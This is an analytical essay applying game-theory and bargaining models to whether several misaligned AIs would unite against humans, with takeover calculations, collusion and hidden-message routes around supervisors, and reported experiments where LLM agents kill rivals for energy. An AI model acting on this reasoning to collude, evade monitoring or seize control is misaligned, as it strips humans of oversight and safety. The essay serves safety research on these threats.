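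More AIs can make humans less safe. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with four parties whose strengths are 3, 4, 5 and 10. Suppose the party with 10 is humanity and the others are AIs. The three AIs have a combined strength of 12, enough to expel humans. Afterwards, none of them is stronger than the other two combined, so their alliance lasts without any binding promise. No two of them would side with humans instead, because humans could then expel both. In this model, two unequal AIs don't attack humans because they distrust each other, but the same distrust keeps an alliance of three stable.

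### What a binding deal changes

B's objection disappears if A can bind itself not to turn on B, perhaps by building a joint successor. Suppose the two AIs agree to expel humans and divide all 100 units of resources in proportion to their strength. A gets about 55 units instead of 30, and B gets about 45 instead of 25. In an alliance with humans on the same terms, A would get only 40 units, and B only about 36.

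The alliance can survive heavy losses. If the fighting destroyed 20 of the 100 units, A would still get about 44 and B about 36. Both would gain unless the fighting destroyed more than the 45 units that humans held.

This result assumes that only the AIs can make binding agreements with each other. If humans could also make binding offers, they could offer B half of everything to change sides, which is more than B gets from A. A could then offer humans 55 units to abandon B, and B could outbid A. When any two parties can defeat the third, two of them can always gain by making a new deal, however the resources are divided. The AIs' alliance is stable only if they can close their deal before humans make a counteroffer, or if humans cannot make a credible one.

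This result also depends on the model's assumption that the stronger side always wins. Suppose instead that having 55 units against 45 gives the AIs only a 55% chance of taking everything. Their expected gain is then the 55 units they already have, minus any losses from fighting. A binding deal makes an attack possible, but attacking is attractive only if joining forces gives the AIs a chance of winning greater than their share of the resources. A surprise attack on software might do that, though a long war of attrition probably would not.

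### When one party dominates and when humans stop mattering

Without binding deals, the outcome depends on whether any party is stronger than the other two combined:

| Humans | A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 15 | Humans can expel both AIs |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | All three survive |
| 30 | 55 | 15 | A takes everything |
| 5 | 49 | 46 | All three survive |
| 5 | 52 | 43 | A takes everything |
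| 45 | 27.5 | 27.5 | A and B expel humans |

In the fourth row, humans survive with only 5 units because the AIs are so evenly matched that those 5 units would decide a fight between them. In the fifth row, the gap between the AIs is larger than humanity's strength, so humans can't change who wins. The fourth row makes weak humans look safer than they would be. In a real fight between AIs with 49 and 46 units, support from a party with 5 would improve the odds only slightly, so neither AI would give up much for it.

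In the last row, the AIs are exactly equal. Neither can expel the other, so they can trust each other without a binding deal. Two copies of one model with identical hardware might come close to this, but one extra delivery of chips would make the weaker AI fear betrayal again.

Results also change if defence is easier than attack. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for rules that require more than a simple majority, so suppose a coalition needs over two-thirds of the group's strength to expel anyone. With the original strengths, the AIs can no longer expel humans, because together they have only 55%. Humans can now form a lasting alliance with either AI, because they would have less than two-thirds of the pair's strength and could not expel their partner. They do better with B, which is weaker and so gets a smaller share, making A the likely victim.

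### Joining against the strongest party

In international relations, a state balances when it joins others against the strongest power, and bandwagons when it joins the strongest power in the hope of sharing the spoils. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, explains the choice with three powers that have 9, 6 and 3 points of strength. Victors divide the loser's strength roughly in proportion to their own. If the weakest power helps the strongest defeat the middle one, it ends up with 5 points and the strongest has 13. If it helps the middle power defeat the strongest, it ends up with 6 points and the middle power has 12. The weakest power is still in danger in the second case, but it is stronger and faces a weaker survivor.

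By the same reasoning, when humans are the strongest party, B should balance against them by joining A. If humans have a strength of 45, A 30 and B 25, B would have about 45 units against A's 55 after a joint victory over humans, but only 36 against humanity's 64 after a joint victory over A. The coalition model and the theory of balancing disagree about B because the slightly weaker survivor loses everything in the coalition model, while in Motin's example it is only in a worse position.

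If A overtakes humans, the theory of balancing predicts a different alliance. For example, if A has 45 units, humans have 30 and B has 25, B and humans should join forces against A. B might have a further reason to side with humans if human-run institutions protected it. The AIs would therefore be most likely to unite against humans while humans are still the strongest party.

Motin tested the theory on three historical periods with three great powers: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth century. In the first two, the weaker powers were allied against the strongest for most of the period. In the third, they never openly allied, but they fought each other less than they fought the strongest.

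These periods were also violent. Motin counted nine "central wars", intense wars that involved most of the great powers and could threaten their survival. They occurred once every 19 years, compared with every 35 years in systems with two great powers and every 39 years in systems with more than three. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two, and the weakest started none. Motin suggests that the second-strongest power can expect the weakest not to help the strongest. The weakest has little reason to want either rival destroyed, since it would be left alone with the survivor.

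If this pattern applied to our example, A would be the most likely to start a war with humans and B the least likely. But three periods is a small sample, and none involved powers that could copy themselves or break into each other's computers. Scholars also disagree about which periods had three great powers. Motin excludes several that others include, such as the years before the Second World War.

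The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued that three roughly equal powers should be at peace, a view that Motin summarises and rejects. If one attacks another, the third must help the victim or face a rival twice its size. A potential attacker can foresee this and so does not attack. This resembles the coalition model's peaceful outcome, but it depends on the third party being able to intervene in time. An AI that could disable its victim within minutes would have less to fear from a rescuer.

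A common enemy is not always enough to create an alliance. The essay *War* describes a model by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita in which a party may fight alongside an enemy, but only if it dislikes their common foe sufficiently more than it dislikes that enemy. In the essay's example, countries joined the Crimean War to oppose Russia, not because they cared about Turkey.

Suppose A is already fighting humans, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and B's help would raise A's chance from 40% to 55%. If B expects to keep 20 units of resources after A's victory but only 5 after a human one, joining A is worth 15% of the 15-unit difference, or 2.25 units. B should stay out if fighting would use up more than that. It should help humans if it expects them to treat it sufficiently better than A would. Two AIs with unrelated goals therefore have no automatic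 reason to prefer each other's victory to a human one, although an AI that expects humans to shut it down may have one.

### How a third party can spoil a settlement

In Fearon's two-party model, a settlement is always possible if both sides know everything relevant, can keep their promises and are not risk-seeking. In *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2016) showed that a third party can make war unavoidable even when all sides know everything relevant and can keep their promises.

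In Gallop's model, three states disagree about a single policy, and each has a preferred point on a line. They are offered the proposal most likely to keep the peace, and each state then accepts it or attacks one of the others. If two states fight, the third can join or stay out. The winner sets the policy for everyone.

Suppose the three parties have to share one climate, measured from 0 (coldest) to 100 (hottest). A wants 0 because cold air helps its computers, humans want 50, and B wants 100 for its factories. If they fight, each party's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and fighting would be as bad for each party as moving the climate another 10 points from what it wants.

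1. If A fought humans alone, it would have a 40% chance of getting 0 and a 60% chance of getting 50. The average is 30 points from A's ideal, and its losses make this as bad as 40. A will therefore reject any climate above 40.
2. B would have about a 36% chance against humans alone. By the same reasoning, it will reject any climate below about 58.
3. Humans could settle with A alone between 20 and 40, or with B alone between 58 and 78. They cannot satisfy both with one climate.

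The third party can also make peace possible again. If A attacked humans, B would do better to join the war than to stay out and let one of them win. A would join a fight between B and humans, and humans would join one between A and B. Every war would therefore involve all three, which makes attacking less attractive. Once they all expect this, A will accept any climate up to 57.5 and B will accept anything above 37.5, so the ranges they accept overlap.

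Gallop proved that this kind of deterrence works only in some cases. Depending on strength, preferences and losses, it can fail because the third party stays out, or because the attacker still prefers war when the third party joins. In historical data that Gallop cites, about 15% of militarised disputes with more than two participants became wars, compared with 2% of disputes between two. This only weakly supports the model, because serious disputes may attract more participants.

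War may be easier to start here than it would be in reality, because the state that wins a two-party war is assumed to set the policy even for a powerful bystander. Under this assumption, A could impose its preferred climate on humans by defeating B, unless humans intervened. In practice, humans might refuse to comply.

More importantly, Gallop's result applies to shared policies, not to cases where three parties are dividing something each can keep for itself, like the data centre's computing power. AIs that want different amounts of electricity may therefore be easier to satisfy than AIs that want incompatible climates. Wanting no human control over any AI is also a policy goal, since one rule might apply to every data centre.

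Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about resources. Ray found that when a society could split along several lines, such as class, religion and geography, the variety of possible splits can make peace impossible, even with complete information and binding payments between groups. The danger is greatest when people are fighting over private, divisible resources, while the variety promotes stability when they are fighting over public goods. AIs and humans could also split along several lines. One AI might side with the other because both are AIs, or with people in the country where its data centres are.

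Part of the disagreement may come from what happens when parties join forces. In Gallop's basic model, each party fights for itself even in a three-way war, while Ray's conflicts are between whole groups. The arithmetic of our example shows why this matters. A peaceful division must give each pair at least what the pair could expect from attacking the third party:

- If chances are proportional to strength, the pairs can expect 55, 75 and 70 units before losses. A division of 45 for humans, 30 for A and 25 for B satisfies them all.
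- If any pair would have an 80% chance of taking everything, each pair needs 80 units, for a total of 240. Each party belongs to two pairs, so this requires a division of 120 units when only 100 exist.

In the second case, peace would be impossible even if each attacking pair lost 10 units, because the pairs would still need 105 units. We cannot infer from convergent goals which case is closer to reality, because that depends on how much better two parties fight together than apart.

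A third party can also widen a war between two others. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* models a central state with an enemy on each side and finds that hidden information on one front can cause war on both, because the result of one war changes the balance of power on the other front. The enemy on the quiet front may join the fighting before the central state wins and grows stronger, as in the Napoleonic Wars. Or the central state may attack one enemy first to gain an advantage over the other, as the paper says happened in the First World War.

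Humans could be the central party. Suppose they start shutting down one AI, A, because they underestimate it. The other, B, may not care about A, but if humans win, they will have all of A's chips and be free to turn on B. B might therefore join the war even though it and humans know each other's strength exactly. To keep B out, humans would have to convince it that they would not shut it down next.

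### Whom to attack first

An AI that plans to defeat everyone must also decide in what order to attack them. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models rulers who can attack neighbouring kingdoms and take over their resources. A ruler's chance of winning depends on both sides' resources and on the technology of fighting, and each victory makes the next one easier. In the version published in 2021, Dziubiński and colleagues found that fighting is incessant when there are many kingdoms. The eventual winner grows slowly and uncertainly at first, then rapidly.

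Attacking the weakest party first lets the attacker use what it captures against the stronger one, but whether this order is best depends on how decisive an advantage in strength is. Suppose A, with 30 units of strength, plans to fight B and humans one after the other and absorbs the strength of anyone it defeats. A's chance of winning each fight is its strength raised to some power, divided by the sum of both sides' strengths, each raised to the same power.

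| Power | How much an advantage matters | A's chance of beating both, starting with B | Starting with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Little | 27.5% | 28.5% |
| 1 | In proportion | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | A lot | 35% | 28% |

When an advantage in strength greatly affects the odds of winning, A should take on B, the weaker party, first. When it has little effect, A does slightly better by taking on humans first. When the odds are proportional to strength, the order makes no difference.

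If humans were the weakest party, an AI in a world where advantages are decisive would target them first. With 45 units for A, 35 for B and 20 for humans, and a power of 2, A has about a 65% chance of beating both if it starts with humans and 59% if it starts with B. Humans who fall behind both AIs could become the first target even if neither AI considers them a serious threat, because they would be the easiest source of resources for the contest with the other AI.

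These calculations leave out the advantage the third party gains by staying out of the first fight. Suppose A and B fight first, each side's chance of winning any fight is proportional to its strength, and the fighting destroys a fifth of A and B's combined 55 units. The winner then has 44 units to use against humanity's 45. Humanity's chance of being the last party standing rises from 45% to about 51%, while A's falls from 30% to 27% and B's from 25% to about 22%. The third party also learns how the winner fights and can choose when to attack.

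In a contest between two AIs and humanity, each party would like the other two to fight first. Wu (2022) argues in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* that this could protect humans, citing a Chinese proverb: "When the snipe and the clam fight, the fisherman gets the profit". An AI might deal with its rivals before attacking humans, which would give people time to recover and quietly gain strength. It might also stop a rival from exterminating humans if their extinction would benefit the rival more.

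B could keep humans' power stations away from A without saving the humans, by seizing the stations itself. Motin found that when one of three great powers seemed about to collapse, the others tried to take as much of its territory as possible. The kingdom of Wu had been allied with Shu for decades when the kingdom of Wei was about to conquer Shu. Wu first tried to send help, and when that failed, it rushed to take Shu's eastern lands before Wei could. In the Mediterranean, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire agreed to divide Egypt's possessions between them.

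An AI's interest in preserving humans could similarly end once humans became too weak to save. The AIs could fight each other in the rush to seize human-held resources, or they could agree beforehand how to divide them. Wu's argument also assumes that no AI can destroy or control the others. It gives humans little reason to feel safe if both AIs can take what humans have without weakening themselves.

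A may still attack while B is watching if waiting is more dangerous. B's watching makes an attack less attractive, but if A expects B to grow faster, A also expects to be weaker relative to B with every month it delays.

### A model of confrontation with one AI

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, from January 2026, calculates when a single AGI would seize control from a single human authority. The AGI earns one unit of reward at each step, but humans may shut it down with probability *p*. Alternatively, it can take over at once, which gives up *C* units of reward but removes the danger for good. The paper assumes that takeover always succeeds. With a discount factor of γ, the AGI compares:

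- **Taking over:** γ/(1 − γ) − C
- **Staying under control:** 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

A far-sighted AGI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step can expect about 50 steps' worth of reward from staying under human control, and 99 from taking over, minus whatever the takeover uses up. It takes over if that amount is less than about 49 steps' worth. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is less than 4 steps' worth. With a factor of 0.5, the AGI stays under control even when the risk of shutdown is 50%.

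The paper also argues that if the AGI would lose nothing by taking over and humans know this, no stable peace exists, because humans would try to shut it down first. Peace is possible if the AGI would do worse by taking over.

The paper conjectures that, among several AGIs, one with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the whole system by forcing the others to react. One misaligned AGI might attack humans early to gain an advantage over another, the two might cooperate, or humans might play them off against each other. The paper does not prove which of these would happen.

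Extending the paper's example shows why the answer could go either way. Suppose the far-sighted AGI knows that after defeating humans it would immediately face a rival and have a 50% chance of losing everything. Taking over is then worth at most 49.5, slightly less than staying under control. The prospect of facing the rival removes the AGI's incentive to attack humans, even if the attack would use up none of its resources.

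Now suppose instead that at each step the rival has a 1% chance of seizing power first and destroying the AGI, and that the AGI could end this danger too by taking over. Staying under control is then worth only about 34, because the AGI faces two dangers instead of one, while taking over is still worth 99 − C. The AGI therefore attacks if C, the reward an attack uses up, is less than about 65 steps' worth, compared with 49 without a rival. The rival deters a takeover in the first case, but here it leads the AGI to launch some attacks that otherwise wouldn't be worthwhile, such as one that uses up 60 steps' worth.

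The conjecture may be right about an AI that can take over alone, but it doesn't cover our original example, where no party can. With strengths of 45, 30 and 25, neither AI has an incentive to attack alone. Each one's incentive depends on whether the other would join, stay out or help humans, so testing the AIs separately could miss the danger. If A and B became able to make binding commitments to each other, both could start to prefer attacking humans, even with the same goals and strength.

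## Whether AIs can bargain more easily with each other than with humans

In the contest between humans, the paperclip AI (A) and the diamond AI (B), humans could try to break up the AIs' alliance by offering B 50 of the 100 units of resources, more than the 45 or so it would get from A. The offer may fail if the AIs negotiate faster than humans do, or if B trusts A's promises more than humans' promises.

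### Why hostile powers might combine against a weaker one

Some people hope to control misaligned AIs by playing them off against each other. One AI would supervise another, and because their goals differ, loyalty wouldn't stop either from reporting the other. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thinks this hope overlooks that powers that are hostile to each other often exploit weaker parties together. Oligarchs who fear and hate each other, for example, still jointly exploit a country's population. Ruthenis thinks this happens because the powerful communicate with each other more often, and more fully, than with the weak.

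In Ruthenis's main example, two rival industrial nations both want to colonise the land of a pre-industrial tribe. They hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. The offer is a good one, but it gradually loses its value:

1. The two nations meet each other many times before either meets the tribe again.
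2. In one of these meetings, the nation that received the offer scores a point by hinting that the tribe dislikes its rival. The rival becomes suspicious, so a trap is less likely to work.
3. After a few more hints, both nations understand what the tribe is planning. The rival makes a counteroffer, perhaps a concession in an unrelated trade treaty.
4. The tribe could not match this offer even if it were present to hear it. The nations settle with each other and divide the land.

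Speed could matter in the same way in our three-way contest. If A and B can exchange a thousand messages between two meetings with humans, A can beat the human offer of 50 units before humans know they need to raise it. B might have asked humans for an offer only to get better terms from A.

But talking quickly doesn't make a promise believable. Even if A can offer B 55 units within a second, B still has to judge whether A will turn on it once humans are defeated. The colonial record is also more mixed than the example suggests. In the Seven Years' War, Britain and France fought against each other alongside Native American allies, although they could communicate with each other far more easily than with those allies.

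Human supervisors might also stop the AIs from talking. Ruthenis expects very capable AIs to get around this by hiding messages in ordinary text, or by predicting each other so well that they need no messages. Similarly, if police separately question three suspects who haven't agreed on an alibi, two who know each other well might guess the same story, while the third, whom they barely know, contradicts it. The two have nothing against the third, who could not take part in their agreement. Ruthenis thinks AIs would leave humans out in this way because good reasoners come to think alike. As we saw with reasoning from similarity, however, thinking alike may help two AIs decide to cooperate without telling them how to divide the proceeds.

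### Property rights for AIs only

Even if the AIs agree on a division, each has to respect the other's share. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that AIs could respect each other's shares while taking everything humans own. They are unsure whether several comparable AIs will exist, since one might dominate the rest, but they don't think people would be safe if several did.

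Two AIs, A and B, could agree to leave each other's things alone unless they first negotiate a trade. They need not agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans, if humans could not put up much of a fight. B might worry that if A steals from humans, it would steal from B too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he is a thief. He may be honest with his neighbours, and A could similarly be honest with other AIs.

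They also expect AIs to build trust in ways that humans cannot, such as by inspecting each other's minds or building a joint successor. If an AI invited people to help design a successor that both sides could trust, people could not design a trustworthy one themselves or tell an honest proposal from a dishonest one.

This is a good reason to think humans would be at a disadvantage, but a weak AI could have the same trouble with a joint successor that a strong AI designed. Guive Assadi of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, makes a similar point in *The case for AI property rights* (2025) about AIs built to enforce treaties. So only AIs of similar ability would have this advantage.

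Yudkowsky and Soares are equally pessimistic about schemes that reward AIs for informing on each other. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine a city of sociopaths governed by a few children, who pay informers from a chest of treasure. This stops working once the sociopaths can take the chest. They expect the pressure to collude to be greatest when humans are about to succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, because the misaligned AIs would then be about to lose their last chance at most of the universe's resources.

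A deadline gives the AIs a shared reason to act, but it makes information about a plot more valuable to humans. Any AI that doubted the plot would work could sell them that information. The scheme is therefore most useful while the chest is still out of reach, and it may give little warning before that changes.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if there are lots of different AIs?* that even a thousand AIs with different strange goals would not protect people if none of them cared about humans. They say that if one in ten did care, those AIs might strike a deal that secured a tenth of the universe for people, but they think developers are nowhere near able to achieve even that rate. Their argument leaves open whether an AI that cares nothing for people could still find them useful as partners.

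### Which causes of war also apply between two AIs

Goldstein argues that information failures and commitment problems make war between AIs and humanity especially likely. If these problems were just as bad between AIs, a common front would be no easier to form than a peace with humans. His argument is about AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models are of little use for understanding systems so strong that they could defeat people with almost no effort.

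Some of his reasons apply to any pair involving an AI, while others depend on how different AIs are from people:

| Problem between AIs and humans | Does it apply between two AIs? |
|---|---|
| There are no past wars from which to judge the odds | Yes, until AIs have fought each other |
| Test scores do not translate into chances of victory | Yes |
| Weapons that work on one side may not work on the other | Much less, since both rely on chips and electricity |
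| One side makes decisions far faster | Only if the AIs run at very different speeds |
| One side may not believe that the other can bargain | Probably not |
| The sides lack shared customs for limiting a war | Partly |

The fifth problem, possibly the most damaging to humans, is that people may see no reason to offer AIs anything. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be obedient, so they may treat human victory as certain. Two AIs are unlikely to make this mistake about each other, so A and B could be discussing terms while human leaders were still debating whether an AI can want anything.

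The last problem concerns focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect. Examples include a coastline and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Each side should hold back only if it has enough reason to expect the other to hold back too, as in the choice between waiting and attacking first. Focal points can provide that reason.

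Focal points usually need symmetry. Armies spare each other's civilians partly because both sides have civilians to lose, but AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's old proposal for a published list of prices, which could be adapted to pair each human city with a cluster of AI chips. Two AIs would not need such a list, because both have data centres and "we don't destroy each other's data centres" is an obvious rule. But AIs with very different designs might find fewer rules obvious, and Goldstein suggests building a variety of designs to make it harder for AIs to act together.

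Shifts in power make it harder to say whether AIs can bargain more easily with each other than with humans. Humans have reason to distrust a deal with an AI that is about to become more powerful than they are, but an AI also wants a partner that won't overtake it. In this respect, it may have less to fear from humans than from another AI, which could double its abilities in a month. Humans are a safer partner only if they don't build a stronger AI to replace it in the meantime.

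### Would taking human property make AIs less secure?

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a farmer can take eggs from his hens without alarming his neighbours because none of them expects to be treated like a hen. Assadi argues that AIs would lack this confidence. If a coalition of AIs took everything humans own, each member would wonder whether it might be next.

Assadi's main comparison is with Alaska, where privately and locally held wealth totals roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win the resulting war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. He therefore proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose from a general collapse of trust.

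He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures don't isolate the damage caused by the seizures.

How strongly this fear would deter an AI depends on how much humans own. Suppose A and B could take all of humanity's resources without losses and divide them in proportion to what each already has. If humans own 45 of the 100 units and B owns 25, B's holdings rise to about 45. The attack is worthwhile for B unless it creates more than a 45% chance that B will later lose everything. If humans own only 5 units and B owns 45, B's holdings rise to about 47, and a risk of just over 5% is enough to deter it. In this simple case, the risk needed to deter an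 attack equals humanity's share of the total, so the precedent protects humans best when they own little.

On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, even a 5% risk may be too high an estimate, because AIs would understand that the rule protects AIs and not humans. Assadi answers that AIs will differ in ability. He imagines weak, medium and strong AIs, and thinks the weak ones would feel threatened if others seized human property. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objects that another obvious place to draw the line is between those who still do useful work and those who don't, since humans might do none while even the weak AIs do some. Assadi replies that progress will eventually make each generation of AIs useless too, so none of them should want a rule that lets others take the property of the useless.

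This reply is persuasive only if AIs expect to become obsolete and cannot upgrade themselves. Assadi suggests that people could be upgraded too, but Filan expects this to be harder, since developers can design AIs for upgrading. The strongest AIs might also have no successors to fear. Assadi says they could still depend on weaker AIs, which might strike or demand higher wages if they felt unsafe. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured chips. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could wreck their own data centres first, leaving no chips to capture.

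Humans' treatment of animals is a problem for Assadi's argument, since people have not stopped eating pigs for fear that more capable AIs will follow their example. He replies that pigs cannot understand a trade or keep to a rule against killing, whereas people can do both. He adds that someone selling ice cream on a beach may understand nothing about Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon doesn't take the ice cream. However, Amazon and the seller are subject to the same courts and police. AIs that had overthrown human institutions would have to set up their own courts and police, and could decide whom to protect.

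Assadi acknowledges that stronger societies have sometimes taken everything from weaker ones, as British settlers did in Tasmania. He thinks this is less likely if AIs develop gradually and join the existing property system while they still need people. He cites AIs' weaknesses as reasons to expect a long period of cooperation, but some of them, such as trouble with online shopping, are already out of date. AIs may therefore have less time to become dependent on the property system than he hopes.

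One reckless AI could also cause property rights to collapse. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting to seize property, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one starts is about 39%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but says the AIs might police each other. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% even if governments adopt his proposal, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI that becomes powerful enough to need nobody else.

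If Assadi is right, a common front against humans is less attractive to AIs that own property, trade with each other and expect to be overtaken. His argument is much less reassuring about AIs that own nothing, because they have no property to lose. He also warns that denying AIs rights would make "AIs against humans" a more obvious way to divide into sides.

### Would an AI prefer humans to a rival AI?

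An AI that owns nothing may still have to choose between working with another AI and making a deal with humans. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI that secretly works against its developers but has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Its developers will soon replace it with a stronger model, which may also be misaligned. The early AI can try to help that model take over or accept payment from humans for revealing what it knows.

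The later AI is a poor partner for the early one. It may want something quite different, especially if developers change the training data between models. It might reward the early AI for its help, but it cannot promise to do so before it exists. The early AI could try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to work in secret, and its own developers failed at the same task while working openly. Humans, by contrast, can negotiate now. Stastny and colleagues compare the early AI to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful, a gamble with a mixed record.

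Humans lose part of this advantage when the other AI already exists, as A does in our example. Lukas Finnveden, also of Redwood Research, still thinks differences among AIs are a strong reason to expect deals to work (*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, 2025). If all AIs formed one bloc that valued every unit of resources equally, even an offer of half the future might achieve little. Suppose humans are 50% likely to keep their word, and the AIs halve the offer's value again because they can't fully trust the evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5% of the future to them, which is enough to deter a takeover attempt that has about a 10% chance of success.

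AIs with different goals also have to worry about whether other AIs will keep their promises. Finnveden therefore thinks humans could change which partner an AI prefers by making a decent effort to be trustworthy.

Humans also have the advantage of already being in control. Suppose A offers B 45% of all resources after a joint takeover, while humans offer B 10% for staying loyal. B thinks humans would stay in control 90% of the time with its help, and that either partner is 50% likely to pay. If a takeover has a 20% chance of success, both offers are worth 4.5% of all resources to B. The share humans must offer rises as the AIs become stronger or better at verifying promises:

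| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that A pays | Value of A's offer to B | Share humans must offer to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 9% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 18% | 40% |
| 80% | 100% | 36% | 80% |

Humans could lower the figures in the last column by becoming more trustworthy. If B were certain that humans would deliver what they offered, they would need to offer only half as much in each row.

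Humans may find it difficult to become trustworthy to AIs, however. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that a few researchers, or even a whole company, cannot commit future governments to anything. AIs are not legal persons, so they cannot own what people pay them or sue if people take it back. An AI could also reasonably fear that people might find it natural to respect only human property. If so, AIs may find it just as natural to respect only the property of other AIs, which counts against Assadi's argument.

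Developers also control much of what an AI sees, and they often deceive AIs in safety tests. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, calls this a "boy who cried wolf" problem, because an AI may dismiss a real offer as another test. It also describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked and a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish did. The experiment shows that a model can respond to an offer from humans, but no other AI made a competing offer.

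Payment in advance would avoid some of these problems. *A taxonomy of barriers* recommends short-term payments that an AI can verify and humans cannot take back, such as computing time that the AI uses at once. Humans control the chips and power stations this requires, while A could offer B only what it already had or hoped to capture. Stastny and colleagues also suggest a foundation whose trustees would hold money for an AI and go to court on its behalf. If A and B cannot yet verify each other's promises, they too may do better under human courts than with none, provided they can bring a case.

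Humans most need B's lasting loyalty, but that may be the hardest thing to bargain for. If B hands over evidence that A is planning an attack, humans can check it and reward B immediately. If B promises not to join A later, humans may be unable to tell whether it means to keep its word, so they will not offer much for the promise. B could also trade away evidence of one plot and join another. Humans would therefore find it easier to bargain for information that exposes an alliance of AIs than for loyalty, and they would have to get that information before the AIs became strong enough to attack without fear of exposure.

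## Experiments in which AI agents compete for scarce resources

The paperclip AI and the diamond AI are hypothetical, but since 2017 researchers have put real AI agents into small simulated worlds where a resource is scarce. Some agents attacked their rivals, while others wasted the resource without fighting over it.

### Learning to fight over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind built a game called Gathering for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two agents move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit.

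The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit kept an agent out of the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit kept an agent out for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the rate of firing were almost always increases.

Gathering is better evidence of rivalry between agents with separate goals than the hide-and-seek experiment, in which OpenAI designed the two teams as opponents. An agent in Gathering earned points only for its own apples, so its only reason to shoot its rival was to leave more apples for itself.

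Leibo and colleagues use "cost of conflict" for the length of time an agent is removed from the game after being hit. In Fearon's model, higher costs make a settlement easier, yet longer removals made these agents more aggressive. The two results are compatible because only the agent that was hit lost out, while the shooter had the apples to itself for longer. The agents also had no way to offer each other a share. Each learned to respond to the other's behaviour as part of the environment, without reasoning about what the other was learning, and this is the main limit on applying the result to AIs that can negotiate.

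Similar agents learned to work together in a second game, Wolfpack. Two wolves chase prey, and both earn a reward if both are nearby when one catches it. The agents hunted together more often when joint captures earned more. Whether they fought or cooperated depended heavily on the rewards available.

### Language models that could share or kill

Agents built on language models start with habits learned from human writing, so they may behave differently from agents that start with no knowledge. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested such agents in GovSim, a simulation in which they had to manage a shared resource without using it up. According to a summary of this work in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), the agents often took too much, and communication was the main thing that helped them cooperate.

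In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents more drastic options. They based their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for resources. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. An agent that reaches an energy source gains 50 units. It can also give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive or give them any other goal.

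When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without being told to. In longer runs with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared a lot and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to share less when it attacked more, and GPT-4.1-mini mostly tried to reproduce.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. In half the conditions, they added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

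| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

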